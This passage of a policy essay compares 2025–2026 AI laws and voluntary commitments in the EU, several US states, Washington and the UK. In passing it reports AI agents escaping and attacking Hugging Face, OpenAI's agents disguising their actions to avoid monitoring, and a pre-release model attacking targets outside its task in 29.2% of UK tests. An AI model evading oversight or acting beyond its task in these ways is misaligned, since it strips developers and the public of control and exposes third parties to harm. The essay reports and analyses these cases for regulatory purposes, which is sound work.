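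On that interpretation, the duty begins after the safeguards have failed. It is unclear whether a court would accept this reading. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another theory from people familiar with the case, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. That would give the Commission a reason to examine what developers do before release, which is when most of the alarming behaviour of 2026 came to light.

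Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, as the Act requires. But she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had therefore asked the two companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A reporting duty cannot solve that problem unless the law also requires developers to monitor their agents.

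By early December 2026 the Commission had fined nobody under these rules. A spokesperson told Bloomberg on 4 December that it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies, although some newspapers had described its requests in October as an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said formal proceedings were planned for that month or January. ZDFheute reports that a complete procedure usually takes months or years, and gives two reasons to expect weak enforcement. An EU official admitted that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement, and the researcher Harshvardhan Pandit thinks the responsible unit needs far more staff and expertise. Four months is too short a time to judge the law by its fines, but the requests have at least produced information that the companies had not published.

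### California, New York and Illinois

California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from AI, in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. Members of Congress led by Zoe Lofgren had objected to SB 1047 in a letter that Casper and colleagues quote, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. That objection applies less to SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose what they do. SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

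California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. This last duty covers internal use before a model's release, and how far the European law covers such use is disputed. California also protects employees who report dangers.

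The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

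This definition gives developers and courts a specific standard to argue about, but it leaves out most of the harms that groups have suffered. The Dutch benefits affair ruined far more than 50 people, but it was not a single incident because the harm came from thousands of decisions over many years. A slow loss of human influence would not count either, even if it were complete. California's threshold is also far below an existential catastrophe, since a building fire can kill more than 50 people.

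California's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither, as far as anyone knows. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring also counts, if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did disguise some of their actions, but the company could dispute whether they met each of these conditions. The law may therefore not have clearly required anyone to report the attack.

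The largest fine is $1 million per violation, while the largest fine OpenAI could face in Europe is several hundred times higher. The law is more likely to embarrass a company than to hurt it financially. *Fortune* reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own published plan required. OpenAI denied this and said the plan's wording was ambiguous. Outsiders can allege a legal violation in such cases, and not only a broken promise, because the law requires companies to publish a plan and follow it.

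New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in scope, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, which can reveal that a developer ignored its own plan. Readers could not discover this from the published plan alone. Audits cannot make a weak plan adequate, so their value depends largely on whether auditors may judge the plan itself or only check whether the company followed it.

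### Colorado and the laws on unfair decisions

Colorado, like the EU, postponed its AI rules. In May 2024 it passed the first broad state law against *algorithmic discrimination*, SB 24-205. The law would have required developers and users of AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination. Users would also have had to assess each system every year. Companies complained about the burden, and legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026.

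They then replaced it in May 2026, before it had applied. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 2027 and drops both the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Instead, people learn that a system is involved in a decision about them and receive an explanation if the result is unfavourable. They can also correct wrong data and ask a person to review the decision.

These rights help someone when a system rejects her because of a mistake in her file, but they do much less to reveal unequal treatment of whole groups, which the assessments might have shown.

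New York City has tried to obtain that evidence directly, but has obtained very little. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to get them independently audited and publish how often each sex and ethnic group passes. If 40% of men and 30% of women pass, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from only 18. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others broke the law and how many didn't use such tools.

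California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give researchers figures that only the companies had before, but the figures will not show whether chatbots cause suicides.

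### Washington and the voluntary accord

The United States has no general federal law on AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that differing rules burden the industry. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but companies may delay preparing to comply with a law that a court might strike down.

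On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and applies only to companies that sign it, and nobody can enforce it in court.

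Trump then named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in October. In the meantime, the FTC can use its existing powers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that several American states are investigating too. The accord could still produce useful evidence if the outside auditors publish their findings, but it will produce much less than the state laws it resembles if they report only to the companies.

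### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has no general AI law either. Its government leaves AI to existing regulators, so the privacy regulator deals with personal data and the medicines regulator with medical software. This can work well for harms to groups that existing law clearly covers. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken equality law by using live face recognition without properly checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The man who sued did not have to prove that it was biased, because an equality duty on all public bodies required the police to look for evidence of bias, as a specialised AI law might have done.

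For the most advanced models, the government relies on tests by its AI Security Institute. According to The Next Web, the institute reported in September 2026 that it had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without some of its safeguards. The model carried out simulated attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. Few laws have produced such direct evidence of how a model behaves before its release.

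However, the institute depends on the developers' cooperation and cannot prevent a release. The system also has gaps where no regulator is clearly responsible. In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

### Did companies keep their own promises?

Where no law covers a risk, the public depends on what developers have promised. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made one of the clearest such promises in the industry, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported.

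Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones might take the lead, which could make the world less safe. This is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023. A promise to stop is easy to make while the danger is distant, and a company has the strongest motive to change it when it might have to keep it. The new policy does commit Anthropic to publishing regular reports on risk, so the company replaced a promise to stop with promises to disclose information.

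California's law would not have prevented the change. It lets a large developer change its safety plan as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore requires a developer to follow only the current version of its plan, so a regulator that wants a fixed limit has to write it into the law.

Seven months later, Soares reports, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If the companies mean this, they object only to stopping alone, and a law that applied to all of them would remove that objection. They could still support the general idea and oppose a particular law.

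### Harms that no list contains

Most of these laws begin with a list of dangerous uses, models or outcomes. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this is a basic mistake because lists assume that legislators can identify harms in advance, that causes stay the same, and that companies won't change their behaviour to avoid the rules. He sees AI as part of a complex system in which developers, customers, markets and regulators constantly react to one another. These reactions can cause harm even if every part of the system looks acceptable by itself, and a rule against that harm may only move it to where fewer people are watching.

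Hiring can illustrate the first problem. Suppose that a qualified woman applies to ten employers, and that each rejects half of all qualified applicants. If they use different and unrelated tools, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

If the employers all use the same tool and it gives her the same score every time, the chance is 50%. Each employer rejects the same share of applicants in both cases, so an inspector who examined the employers one by one would find no difference. The attack on Hugging Face is a similar example for catastrophic risk, because a test of a single agent could have missed what the agents did together.

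Paz expects companies to respond to risk categories by redesigning their products around them. A seller might divide a high-risk system into several parts, none of which is high-risk, or describe a program that ranks applicants as a tool for organising files. Companies can also become good at paperwork without making anything safer. He says more detailed categories would not help, because the problem is treating risk as a fixed property of a product. He proposes that regulators study how the people and organisations involved influence one another, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as they learn.

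Legislators can reply that their lists are not fixed. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the bans under review and update the computing threshold, and the ban on intimate deepfakes was a later addition. Lists also tell people in advance what they may not do, which a government owes them before it fines them. Paz's proposal to simulate how companies would respond to a rule depends on assumptions about their behaviour, and if those are wrong, the forecast will be too. His argument is also largely conceptual, and researchers would need measurements from before and after a particular AI law to show that it had moved harm elsewhere.

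His criticism is still right about timing, because a list usually grows only after somebody has noticed a new harm. That delay may be acceptable for a harm that a court can later compensate, but not for an irreversible one. Duties that don't depend on a category would help, such as reporting any serious incident or near miss, whatever the type or number of systems involved. Regulators would also have to combine reports from different companies. Casper and colleagues concluded that the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and four other countries all had considerable room for more rules that produce evidence.

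### The laws compared

The first row groups together older laws in several countries. The last two rows describe policies that rely on voluntary cooperation.

| Law or policy | Trigger | Mainly protects | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older laws on discrimination and privacy | Usually a proven harm or violation | Members of protected groups | Findings about particular companies and public bodies |
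| Take It Down Act (US) | Publication of an intimate image without consent | Victims of sexual deepfakes, mostly women and girls | Removal requests and criminal cases |
| AI Act, bans (EU) | Type of use | Children, women, minorities and other vulnerable people | Little until somebody breaks a ban |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU, from December 2027) | Type of use | Job applicants, students, borrowers, benefit claimants and suspects | Technical records and assessments of effects on rights |
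| AI Act, systemic-risk duties (EU) | Capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Society at large | Model tests, risk assessments and incident reports |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The public at large | Safety plans, model reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | The public at large | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours |
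| SB 315 (Illinois) | Development of the most advanced models | The public at large | Audits of developers |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado, from January 2027) | Use in important decisions | Job applicants, borrowers and others whom the decisions affect | Explanations to individuals |
| Hiring audits (New York City) | Use of certain hiring tools | Women and ethnic minorities | Published pass rates by group, where employers comply |
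| SB 243 (California) | Operation of a companion chatbot | Children and people in crisis | Yearly counts of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 |
| White House Accord (US) | A company's signature | The public at large | Outside audits |
| AI Security Institute tests (UK) | A developer's cooperation | The public at large | Test results from before and after release |
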